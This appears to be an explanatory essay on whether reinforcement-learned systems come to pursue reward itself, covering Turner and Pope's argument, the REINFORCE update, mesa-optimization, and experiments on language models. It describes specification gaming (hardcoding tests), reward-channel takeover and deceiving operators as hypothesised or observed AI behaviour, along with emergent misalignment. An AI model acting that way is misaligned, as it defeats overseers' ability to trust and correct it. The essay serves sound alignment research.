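# Reward as reinforcement of earlier thoughts, and why values come to concern the world

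## Reinforcement learning and the question about reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward follows, and a learning process uses that number to change the system. Engineers have trained programs this way to play chess and Go, and AI companies use it to turn networks that predict text into assistants that answer questions and write software. Many neuroscientists describe part of how animals and people learn in much the same terms, with a brain signal in place of the number.

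In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), argued that the word "reward" is misleading because it suggests something the learner wants. In their view, reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, and most of those thoughts are about things in the world, such as a nearby pizza shop or the friends one is about to meet. They think this is why people come to care about friends, food and dogs more than about a signal in their own brains, and that a machine trained on reward need not come to want reward either. Other researchers expect a sufficiently capable machine to pursue the reward itself.

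### An agent in a maze

An agent is whatever perceives a situation and acts in it. Suppose the agent is a small robot in a maze. It perceives which square it is on, and at each step it can move north, south, east or west. Its policy is the part of it that turns what it perceives into actions. Here, the policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for choosing a move on each square. A scoring program outside the robot tracks its position and gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the exit door and 0 at every other step.

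The return is the total reward of one attempt. Designers usually let later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ is the reward after the second, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a robot that reaches the door on its fourth step gets a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it needs ten steps, the return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A policy with a high expected return (the average over many attempts) therefore takes short routes, although nobody has written an instruction to do so. The scoring program sends the reward to the learning process, and the robot itself may have no sensor that registers it.

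### Policies, value estimates and plans

The robot could learn to reach the door by several methods, only some of which use a forecast of reward when choosing what to do.

One family of methods, called policy gradient methods, trains the policy directly. The policy is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), that takes in the current square and outputs a probability for each move. At first the robot wanders. When it happens to reach the door, the learning process adjusts the parameters to make the moves it took on the way more probable on those squares, in proportion to the reward that followed. Deciding which earlier moves to strengthen is called credit assignment. The procedure does not require the network to represent or predict reward.

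In another method, the agent learns to forecast reward. The robot keeps a table that lists, for each square, a guess of the return it can expect from there. As the robot corrects each guess using the guess for the next square, the square beside the door comes to hold 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. To act, the robot steps to the neighbouring square with the highest number. Textbooks call these guesses "values", which makes them easy to confuse with values in the ordinary sense, meaning lasting dispositions to steer towards something. "Value estimate" is a safer name for a forecast of reward.

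An agent can also plan if it has a world model, an internal picture of how things are and what would follow from an action. The robot tries out routes on its internal map before it moves, and takes the route that scores best. The score determines what the agent pursues, so if the designers use predicted reward as the score, the agent pursues reward. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical idealization by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. AIXI always picks the action that it expects to bring the most future reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would maximize reward, but doubts that trained networks resemble it.

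Practical systems mix these methods. Many policy gradient systems train a value estimator alongside the policy to judge whether an attempt went better than expected. Engineers discard the estimator after training. Game-playing programs often keep all the parts and use them to search ahead. Turner made his original argument about policy gradient methods without a world model, and he was less sure how far it applied to the others.

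### How a language model meets reward

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The learning process compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. There is no reward at this stage. The pretrained network can continue almost any kind of text, including text about artificial intelligence and how people train it. Unlike the maze robot, it can therefore already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

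Reinforcement learning comes next, and the terms used for the maze also apply here. The network is the policy, the prompt and the text so far are its observation, and each new token is an action. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer.

Where the number should come from is less obvious, since nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) identified the lack of suitable reward functions as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning on real-world problems, partly because users have only an implicit understanding of what they want. They proposed learning the reward function from interaction with the user. In the version that AI companies adopted, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward.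 For tasks with checkable results, scoring can be automatic. A program can run tests on code or compare the last line of a calculation with the known answer, and another language model can mark an essay against a list of criteria. In this report, "grader" means any of these processes, programs or models that score a language model's output.

The grader's number normally goes to the learning process, as in the maze, and does not appear in the text the model reads when it picks its next token. When a customer later uses the finished model, there is usually no grader.

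### From Thorndike's cats to a textbook formula

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike put hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever, and found that the cats escaped faster over repeated trials. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), he stated the principle of reinforcement as the law of effect: when satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur in it, while discomfort that follows it weakens the connection. The law describes how the link between a situation and a response changes. It does not establish whether a cat pressing the lever is trying to get satisfaction, to get free, or only to press the lever.

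Modern definitions are less careful on this point. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, describes the subject as learning how to act so as to "maximize a numerical reward signal". This could mean that the learning process maximizes reward by pushing the policy towards higher return, which is roughly true by design, although real training stops well short of the best possible policy. It could also mean that the trained agent chooses its actions because it expects reward from them. The second reading is a claim about what goes on inside the agent, and the design of the learning process does not establish it.

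Popular accounts tend to conflate the output of the reward function with what the agent pursues. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Michael Cohen and Hutter explain that reinforcement learning "lets the software figure out how to maximise the reward", which attributes the aim to the software. *Two notions of a goal*, a December 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the two separate names. The output of the reward function is the agent's "success metric", and the states that its learned policy leads it to pursue are its "target states".

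### The gap as researchers stated it in 2019

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) drew the distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, three years before Turner and Pope took it up. They separated what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. Their simplest example is a bottle cap, which people have refined until it holds water in very well, but which doesn't optimize for anything itself. A neural network might be like the cap, or it might run its own search, comparing possible plans against an internal objective, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer. The learning process selects networks by a "base objective", which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The internal objective is whatever happened to produce good results during training, and it can differ from the base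 objective.

Their illustration is a maze in which every exit door is red and the reward is 1 for reaching a door. In training, a robot that steers towards red things earns as much reward as one that steers towards doors. The trained robot is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects. *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), a companion essay by co-author Vladimir Mikulik, describes possible outcomes, including a robot that still finds the door, one that breaks down and walks into walls, and one that competently heads for the red object in every maze. The last is the worrying case, because the robot is still skilled in the new maze but pursues the wrong goal. The door-seeking and red-seeking robots had the same reward function. Although this is a thought experiment, it is enough to refute the inference from "training selected for X" to "the trained system wants X".

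Both texts use evolution as a real example. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of its genes, yet it produced people who decide not to have children. Mikulik argues that if people cared about replication directly, donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular. The analogy is loose, and Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

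Mikulik also argues from the mechanics of training that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective. A policy makes each decision without access to the reward, which only changes the policy between actions, and he argues that one cannot pursue what one has no direct access to. This doesn't seem to follow, because people pursue things they know of only by inference, such as a good reputation among strangers. Similarly, a network that had somehow acquired the idea of a scoring program could aim for a high score without ever reading the number. The mechanics do show that a policy does not come to aim at reward merely because reward was used to train it.

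A robot that wanted the scoring program to output 1 would also have gone to the red door every time in the maze, a possibility that neither text dwells on. We could not distinguish this robot from the other two by their success in training. The 2019 argument therefore shows that a trained system might not want reward, but it doesn't rule out that it does.

When Turner published his argument in 2022, Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk replied that their paper already contained the central point. Turner answered that the paper still calls reward an "objective", and that it focuses mostly on what training selects for and too little on which thoughts a given reward strengthens. Van Merwijk thought this was largely a difference in terminology. Turner later reread Mikulik's essay and said it made more of the point than he had remembered.

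### Who disputes what

The disagreement mixes three questions that can have different answers. The first is what reward does to a learner. Turner and Pope answer that it reinforces the computations that led to it, and the objections mostly concern how many kinds of learning algorithm this describes. The second is where human values come from. They answer that the brain's reward system builds them by the same process, which is a claim about neuroscience and psychology, and there are rival explanations. The third is whether trained systems come to pursue reward itself. Turner expected that they generally would not, at least as their main aim, and this answer has met the most resistance in AI safety.

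Others have expected the opposite. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described reinforcement learning as typically creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. He warned of an inherent tendency towards wireheading, which means obtaining the signal directly instead of through the things that normally cause it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Cohen and colleagues, gives a detailed argument. It considers an idealized agent that must learn its goal from its observations. The agent's designers send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this, so it has a reason to take over the channel. This is the same reasoning as in the red doors example, with "reward sent" in place of "something red". However,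 the argument assumes an agent that observes its reward and treats it as evidence about its goal. A policy trained in the ordinary way need not do either, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether large networks come to behave like the idealized agent.

Turner has named two prominent people as holding that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers more or less by definition. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, whom Turner cites for *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. Yudkowsky's own words are more guarded. He denies that training hard on an exact loss function (a measure of error, which training reduces) makes that function the system's goal, and he too points to humans and genetic fitness. He warns that even if a very capable system did come to want a high reward signal, it would kill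 its operators, because it could also get the signal by deceiving or replacing the people who issue it.

Yudkowsky and Turner have a deeper disagreement about whether engineers can use reward to make a system care about the world. Yudkowsky holds that no known method can use rewards to point a system at particular things in its environment, as opposed to its sense data and the reward itself. He grants that humans ended up caring about their surroundings at least in part, but he does not think engineers know how to bring this about. Turner and Pope consider the human case the best available evidence that reward can build concern for the world.

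The other is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. The evidence for his view is mostly Turner's report of a talk at an alignment workshop, probably Bengio's *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023). According to Turner, Bengio confidently claimed that trained policies would by default maximize reward even in situations unlike their training, and cited Cohen's work in support. A reader of Turner's report suggested that Bengio might have meant only that training searches for a policy with maximal reward. Turner didn't think so, but added that Bengio had later seemed to soften the claim, in a way Turner could not reconcile with the slides.

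## How reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it

Turner set out the mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which he credits to many conversations with Pope. In his main example, someone goes out for pizza with friends after work and takes a bite. The taste triggers a reward signal in the brain, and credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions responsible for it, making them more likely in similar situations.

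Turner's examples of such thoughts include that it will be fun to see the friends and that the pizza shop is nearby. Others are closer to habits, such as taking out your wallet after ordering at a till, lifting a slice when it is in front of you and you are hungry, and biting when it is near your mouth. Most of these thoughts link a situation to a response, which is also how Thorndike described what his cats learned. Turner applies the idea to mental steps, such as noticing that a shop is close, as well as to movements.

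None of these thoughts is about reward. The signal arrives after them and changes how likely they are to recur, without adding a thought about reward. Turner also considers a diner who sits down thinking that the pizza will be very rewarding and will activate his reward circuitry. The same bite strengthens that thought, and over many meals he comes to act more for the sake of reward. But he also had to notice the shop and walk through its door, so the reward strengthens some of his thoughts about the world too.

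We can use the equations of particular algorithms to check whether reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. The equations don't determine how often a learner thinks about reward in the first place.

### The REINFORCE update

The clearest case is REINFORCE, an early family of policy gradient methods and one of those Turner names. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined it by the change it makes to each parameter w of the network after an action:

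Δw = α(r − b)e, where e = ∂ ln g / ∂w

Here g is the probability the network gave to the action it took. The term e, which Williams calls the eligibility, measures how much the logarithm of that probability would rise if w rose slightly. A positive e means increasing w would have made the action more likely. The reward is r, and b is a baseline subtracted from the reward. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

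Reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. The eligibility depends on what the network perceived and did, and the reward determines whether the learning process pushes the parameters towards repeating the action or away from it, and how hard. When the reward comes only at the end of an attempt with k steps, the rule adds up the eligibilities of all the steps:

Δw = α(r − b)[e(1) + e(2) + … + e(k)]

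A running total for each parameter is enough to compute the sum. Each term depends on the network's activity at that step and not on the later reward, so the total is complete before the reward arrives and the two are multiplied.

Williams proved that when every parameter has the same constant learning rate, the average update points in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. He describes the aim as searching all possible parameter settings for the one with the highest expected reward.

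The baseline does not affect the average update, as long as it does not depend on which action the network chose. The action probabilities add up to 1, so a change in w that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The baseline's contributions therefore cancel when averaged over the actions.

In practice, the baseline matters a great deal. Suppose the network can take two actions, and both earn a positive reward but one earns more. With a baseline of 0, the update strengthens whichever action the network tries, and Williams points out that a run of early luck can fix the network on the worse one. With a baseline between the two rewards, trying the better action strengthens it and trying the worse one weakens it. A common baseline is the average of recent rewards, so the update strengthens an action only when it earns more than usual. Turner's diner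 would learn more from a surprisingly good pizza than from his usual one if his brain worked this way.

### One step with three thoughts

A small calculation shows what the rule does to thoughts that earn the same reward but differ in how often they occur. Suppose that a cleaning robot chooses among three thoughts and acts on the one it chooses. Each thought i has a score zᵢ, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

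pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the change in each option's score after a single choice. If A is the reward minus the baseline and the step size is 1, the chosen option's score rises by (1 − p)A, where p is its probability, and every other option's score falls by that option's own probability times A. These changes add up to zero, so the update moves probability from some options to others.

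To find the average change in one option's score, we weight these outcomes by how often each choice occurs. The result, which *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves as a lemma, is

expected change in zᵢ = pᵢ(Rᵢ − V)

where Rᵢ is the reward for option i and V is the average reward under the current probabilities. An option gains if it earns more than average, and it gains in proportion to how often the learner already chooses it.

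Let the robot earn 1 for putting trash in the bin and 0 otherwise. It might do so because it thinks of the trash, or because it thinks of doing whatever earns reward. The average reward is 0.499 + 0.001 = 0.5, and one average step gives these results:

| Thought | Probability before | Reward | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drop the trash in the bin" | 0.499 | 1 | +0.2495 | 0.621 |
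| "Wander" | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.378 |
| "Do what earns reward" | 0.001 | 1 | +0.0005 | 0.00097 |

The thought about reward leads to as much reward as the thought about trash, yet it becomes slightly rarer. Its score rises by only 0.0005, because the robot has the thought once in a thousand choices and so rarely gets a chance to strengthen it. This increases the thought's weight (the exponential in the formula) by about 0.05%, while the total weight of the three thoughts grows by about 3.1%, nearly all of it from "drop the trash in the bin". A thought's probability is its share of the total weight, so the probability of the thought about reward falls. After a second step of the same kind, the thought about trash has a probability of 0.724 and the thought about reward has a probability of 0.00089.

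The exact figures depend on the step size. With very small steps, the probability of the thought about reward would rise slightly at first, because "drop the trash" and "wander" start out almost equal, and then fall once "drop the trash" had pulled ahead. The ratio between the two rewarded thoughts would still grow from the start. Here it grows from 499 to 1 to about 640 to 1 in the first step. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a 2026 post from an alignment research group, proves that in continuous training, if two options share the highest reward and at least one option does worse, the ratio of the likelier to the less likely always increases. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

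Real training uses samples instead of averages, so chance affects the result. If the robot happened to choose "do what earns reward" on its first attempt, a single update would raise that thought's probability from 0.001 to about 0.0021. When Geodesic simulated training with two equally rewarded options that started out equally likely, different runs ended up favouring different options. The runs varied more when batches were small and steps were large.

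The calculation also depends on the two thoughts earning the same reward. Geodesic considers a system that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but can also use a trick that always earns the reward. If the trick starts out rare enough, the system learns the honest method first. With enough training, the trick replaces it, because in this model training always ends up favoring the option with the highest reward. So a low starting probability protects the robot from a thought about reward only if that thought earns nothing extra or training stops early enough.

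### What counts as a thought in a network

A maze robot or a language model does not choose its thoughts from a list of three. In a network, the word "thought" could refer to at least two things.

Many language models write reasoning text before their answer. Each token of that text is an action with its own probability, so REINFORCE applies to it directly. If a model writes "the user wants the dates sorted" and then produces code that passes the tests, the update makes both that sentence and the code more likely after similar prompts. If the model had instead written "the tests only check the first three dates", the update would make that sentence more likely. Researchers can test whether training on the same rewarded act with different reasoning produces different models.

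A thought can also be a pattern of activations, the numbers that the network computes between its input and its output. The network usually computes these without randomness, so an activation has no probability for the update to raise. Williams showed how activations can still receive credit. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, works backwards from the chosen action and calculates how each internal parameter affected that action's probability. The learning process then changes all these parameters at once.

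Geodesic uses the word "cognition" for both meanings, and shows why the calculation with three thoughts can also apply to hidden ones. Suppose a network has several internal patterns, each leading to various actions with certain probabilities. A pattern's effective reward is the average reward of the actions it leads to. In Geodesic's model, patterns gain and lose probability just as actions do. The model assumes that each pattern has its own adjustable score, which nobody has shown to be true of a real network. Geodesic also says that its models prove nothing about language models.

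A real network uses the same parameters in many situations, so a change made in one situation carries over to others. This is what "more likely in similar situations" means in the pizza example. Turner illustrates it with a creature that already runs away from wolves. If it meets a bear and becomes afraid, a small update can teach it to run from large furry animals in general, because it already has most of what it needs. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical essay from March 2026, makes the same assumption in a toy model of training on many tasks. If a model reasons about its grader more often in one environment, it also does so somewhat more often in others, and the increase is larger in more similar environments.

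Turner admits that describing these updates in English may be misleading, since a change to millions of parameters need not correspond to any sentence. He thinks it is still better than the usual description of agents as maximizing reward. The equations support his account of how reward acts, but they do not show that it strengthens thoughts as distinct as "the pizza shop is nearby".

### Why bystanders gain too

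Turner and Pope use "antecedent thought" to mean a computation that was active before the reward and partly responsible for it. The learning process cannot reliably distinguish the computations that were responsible from those that were not. Williams writes that REINFORCE, when the reward comes only at the end, spreads credit or blame "uniformly over all past times", and gives this as a reason it is slow. If the maze robot walks in a circle and then finds the door, the update strengthens the moves of the circle as well as the final approach. In a language model with one reward per answer, a pointless aside gets the same multiplier as the step that solved the problem.

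Credit also spreads across whatever the network perceived at the time. For a simple unit that either acts (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), Williams's rule becomes

Δw = α(r − b)(y − p)x

where p is the probability of acting and x is the strength of the input that reaches the unit through the parameter w. Suppose that such a unit controls whether the robot grabs. It has one input for "trash in view" and one for "the wall is blue", with both parameters at 0, so it grabs with probability 0.5. In a blue room with trash on the floor, both inputs are 1. The robot grabs and earns a reward of 1. With a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, each parameter rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The blue wall had nothing to do with the success, but it gets as much credit as the trash.

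More varied experience corrects this. Suppose the robot enters a blue room with no trash, where it now grabs with probability 0.56. If it grabs at nothing and earns 0, the parameter for the blue wall drops by about 0.22, almost back to where it began, while the parameter for trash stays at 0.25 because that input was off. If blue walls and trash had only ever appeared together, reward would never have separated their parameters. The maze with red doors posed the same problem.

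*Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview of Turner and Pope's wider account of learned values, suggests that brains assign credit just as crudely. When a baby gets a lollipop into its mouth, the brain's inborn reward circuits have no information about what a lollipop is or how the baby got it. They might strengthen every computation that ran in the last 30 seconds and was not already running just before. That would include any random twitches as well as the useful act of reaching for a bright red disc.

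According to the overview, the twitches don't build up, because they are as likely to come before a bad outcome as a good one. Any that survive would look like tics. Reaching for red discs keeps leading to sugar, so it keeps gaining strength. The 30-second rule is only a guess at what the brain might do, and the overview acknowledges having no good explanation of how people get better at assigning credit as they grow up. An adult can realize years later that a decision was a mistake and learn from it, even though no reward signal marks the decision at that moment.

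Crude credit assignment gives reasons both for and against Turner's conclusion. A learner picks up many influences connected with the things around it when rewards arrived, which fits his picture of people who care about friends, food and dogs. But a passing thought about reward can also gain strength without having helped bring the reward about. Unlike a twitch, such a thought might regularly accompany success, if the learner tends to think about reward when it is trying hard.

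### What Turner corrected

Turner has narrowed the claim twice since he published it. The original essay said that in policy gradient methods reward reinforces antecedent computations, meaning ones that already existed. In November 2022 he added a note that this "is not true in general", and rewrote the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Reward can do this by creating new computations as well as by strengthening old ones. In the pizza example, a diner who overeats might acquire a new thought, that he shouldn't buy pizza when he is mostly full.

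The grabbing robot shows why the correction was necessary. Both of its parameters started at 0, so at first neither the trash nor the wall affected whether it grabbed. The robot had no habit of grabbing trash for the reward to strengthen, and the update created one. Turner still thinks that learning is easier when it builds on what the network already has, as with the wolves and the bear. "Reward strengthens earlier thoughts" is therefore a useful approximation, but it isn't always true.

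The correction weakens one simple argument for his conclusion, which is that a network that never thought about reward could not learn to do so through training, because reward only strengthens existing thoughts. Training could build such a thought, but it would need something in the network to build it from. In the formula for the grabbing unit, a parameter changes only if its input x is not zero, so if nothing in a network corresponds to the scoring process, the update has little to connect to the network's actions. It has much more to connect in a network trained on text about how people train AI systems.

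In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to policy gradient methods without a world model. His examples were REINFORCE and PPO, a later method that AI companies have used widely on language models.

### Schedule or objective

Turner also argues that a reward function is a reinforcement schedule, a plan for which behaviour to strengthen and when, and that designers should judge it by the learner it produces. He thinks most practitioners instead treat it as a statement of how good various outcomes are, so they would read a reward for putting trash away as a measure of how much the designer values a clean floor. In decision theory, a function of that kind is a utility function, which a decision-maker uses to compare outcomes before choosing.

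The update formula gives him some support. A utility function ranks outcomes whether or not they happen, but a reward has no effect unless the learner reaches the situation that triggers it. In the maze where every door was red, the reward function gave 0 for reaching a red object that was not a door. The maze contained no such object during training, so that 0 never entered an update and did not affect what the robot learned.

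His best test case is reward shaping, which he calls the most prominent counterexample to the view that reward expresses what the designer ultimately wants. The maze robot may wander for a long time before it gets any reward, so designers often add small bonuses for progress, such as a little reward for each step toward the door. They add these bonuses to strengthen useful moves early on, as a dog trainer gives a biscuit for a half-finished trick, and not because they think being closer to the door is good in itself.

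Those who treat reward as the objective have a good reply, because the safe way to design such bonuses relies on the idea of maximizing return. Give each square a number Φ that measures its closeness to the door, with Φ equal to 0 at the door itself and negative elsewhere. For each step, pay a bonus of

γΦ(next square) − Φ(current square)

where γ is the discount factor. When we add up the discounted bonuses along any route to the door, everything cancels except −Φ(starting square). That amount is the same for every route, so the bonuses do not change which route has the highest return. A careless designer might pay for each step towards the door without charging for steps away from it. The robot could then earn more by pacing back and forth than by leaving, and we would predict this failure by asking which behaviour maximizes reward. Shaping shows that an individual reward need not express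 what the designer values. It does not show that the total return is a poor guide to where training leads.

The size of rewards raises a similar difficulty. Turner describes a language model that completes the words "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. A policy gradient method keeps strengthening "wedding" until the model hardly ever says anything else, even though the rewards could be taken to mean that weddings are only somewhat better. In 2023 he and a collaborator proposed changing the update so that each reward would add a fixed amount to a word's score and then stop. If both words started out equally likely, the model would settle at about 62% "wedding" and 38% "party". They tried the change on a very small network playing a repeated game against its own previous moves. The network did not collapse onto one strategy, but its behaviour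 varied between runs and may have been drifting towards choosing at random.

Turner regards the collapse onto "wedding" as a defect, which seems fair given what people want from such a model. But we would also expect this collapse from a process that maximizes expected reward, since always saying "wedding" is the best policy under those numbers. The reinforcement view describes each update accurately, while the objective view is often better at predicting where a long series of updates will end up, at least for options that the learner keeps trying.

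Turner says his point about schedules should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates. This seems too strong for the robot that chooses actions using its table of value estimates. Its rewards affect the numbers it uses to rank its options, which is close to what a utility function does.

Some of Turner's readers accept a narrower version of his claim. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a 2023 reply, agrees that a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily act to maximize reward, but adds that capabilities researchers are trying to build systems that do maximize a reward function. Turner doesn't deny that training selects for reward, and he still finds it useful to ask what training selects for, mainly to think up possible failures. He then asks which computations the rewards would have to strengthen in a particular learner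 to cause each failure.

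## Does the reasoning behind a rewarded act change what is learned?

If reward strengthens thoughts as well as acts, two models rewarded for the same act can learn different things if they reached it by different reasoning. The reasoning should make no difference if reward strengthens only acts. Since 2025, several teams have run relevant experiments on language models. Many use programming tasks in which a model can either solve the problem or write code that merely passes the tests, for instance by hardcoding the expected answers. Merely passing the tests is a form of specification gaming, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

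Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Researchers collect finished answers and adjust the model to make every token in them more probable. When the model has just written the answers, this is equivalent to the REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 and no baseline, so the results are relevant to policy gradient methods. If the answers came from somewhere else, the model's own thoughts didn't lead to them, so the comparison with reward is looser.

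### Honest code after suspicious reasoning

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to teach a model to game tests without training it on any answers that did so. Turner, who mentored the project, had suggested that rewarding only the right outcomes might still teach the wrong thing. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by writing a special case for the wrong one. In a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's request), they told the model to pass the tests even if that took special cases, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. With this prompt, 28% of its answers gamed the tests.

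The team discarded those answers. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used another language model to find any remaining special cases. Azarbal also checked many answers by hand and removed two or three more. This left 146 honest answers, each with the reasoning that GPT-4o-mini had written before its code.

They then trained GPT-4o-mini on honest answers in two ways. One kept the system prompt that encouraged gaming the tests, and the other removed it, so the model learned to answer an ordinary request honestly. On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the prompt gamed the tests less than before, while the model trained without it gamed them significantly more. The second model gamed them almost as much as a model trained with the prompt on answers that all gamed the tests.

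The likely cause is the reasoning, which the filter did not require to be honest. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentions the test cases, in 32% it says it intends to pass them, and in 20% it points out that one is wrong. In one text, it considers adding a condition to get around the incorrect tests, then writes the correct function. Training without the system prompt made the model think this way more often when nobody had asked it to, and a model that more often considers gaming the tests will sometimes do it.

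Turner called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces earlier computations, though he said his prediction had been less precise than the finding. One reader replied that many people would have thought the outcome fairly likely if they had heard the experiment described, and that Turner's view deserved credit mainly for suggesting the experiment.

Both versions of the training used honest code preceded by the same kind of reasoning, but their prompts differed. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of suspicious reasoning depends on whether the prompt accounts for it. It does not compare suspicious reasoning with innocent reasoning before the same code. Readers proposed training on the code alone or rewriting the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that both would be valuable.

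Without those tests, the code might still have carried some trace of the prompt. Earlier work on "subliminal learning" found that a model can pick up a trait from text with no visible connection to it. The team expected such hidden traces to have little effect on a different model, so they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Gaming rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, but every model gamed the tests more when trained without the prompt than when trained with it. Hidden traces are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though they may explain some of it in GPT-4o-mini, where it was largest.

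The two models that improved had already gamed the tests often. One reader suggested that a model which already thinks about gaming tests has less to learn from more such reasoning than from the honest code that follows it. If so, training strengthened both the reasoning and the act, and which effect was stronger depended on what each model already did. The team also cautions that this effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models game tests, since ordinary training does not swap prompts in this way.

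### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting reverses this procedure. Researchers train a model on answers that show an unwanted behaviour, but add an instruction that asks for that behaviour, then test the model without the instruction. Two teams came up with the idea independently and published it in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with a harmless case. They took short mathematics questions in English and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. When the system prompt during training said "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered unrelated questions in English, still often in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no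 capitals. The training answers were the same in all three cases, and only the stated reason for one of their features changed.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to specification gaming in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, on programming answers that all hardcoded the visible test. The model learned to hardcode when trained with an ordinary prompt, but it hardcoded less and solved more problems correctly when the training prompt included an instruction to write code that works only on the given test. With two of the four versions of this instruction, it solved more problems than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding a particular programming language, worked much worse, so a change of prompt between training and testing can't alone explain the result.

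The method also reduced harassment in the same model, and it reduced flattery and reliance on a misleading clue in two other small models. But it could be sensitive to small changes in wording. When the goal was to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, but "respond as if" worked much less well.

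Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how surprising the behaviour is. An instruction that asks for Spanish makes a Spanish answer probable before any training, so training has little left to change. The softmax update from the cleaning-robot example gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. With a reward of 1 and no baseline, the update raises the chosen option's score by 1 − p, where p is that option's probability. Suppose a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt and 0.95 after the instruction. A single update then raises its score by 0.99 in the first case and by 0.05 in the second. Capitals remain surprising in both cases, so the model still learns them.

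The same explanation fits the experiment with honest code. When a prompt told the model to pass the tests, reasoning about tests was unsurprising, and training changed the model's reasoning little. Without the prompt, reasoning about tests was surprising, so the model had more to learn from it.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues trained a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and the name Bob with Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction drew out the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it protected the model. In four of the five cases they checked, the correlation between the two was between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case is harder to explain, because none of the instructions made Qwen-2-7B hardcode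 anything before training, yet they still protected it. The instructions might have made hardcoding less surprising without making it common enough to show up in samples, but Wichers and colleagues did not establish this.

### When a narrow habit spreads

These experiments matter more where training on one bad habit spreads to unrelated behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may express hostility towards humanity when asked an ordinary question. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on three sets of answers that have this effect. When they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example, the broader misalignment almost disappeared, but the model still wrote insecure code, even without the prompt. A prompt describing the flaw in the code also worked, but a similarly worded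 one that didn't mention the flaw did not.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training strengthens only acts. Both models learned to write insecure code from the same examples, but only one became hostile elsewhere. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on insecure code with no explanation treats the code as a sign of bad intent and shifts towards being the kind of assistant that has such intent. If the prompt already declares the intent, the shift is unnecessary.

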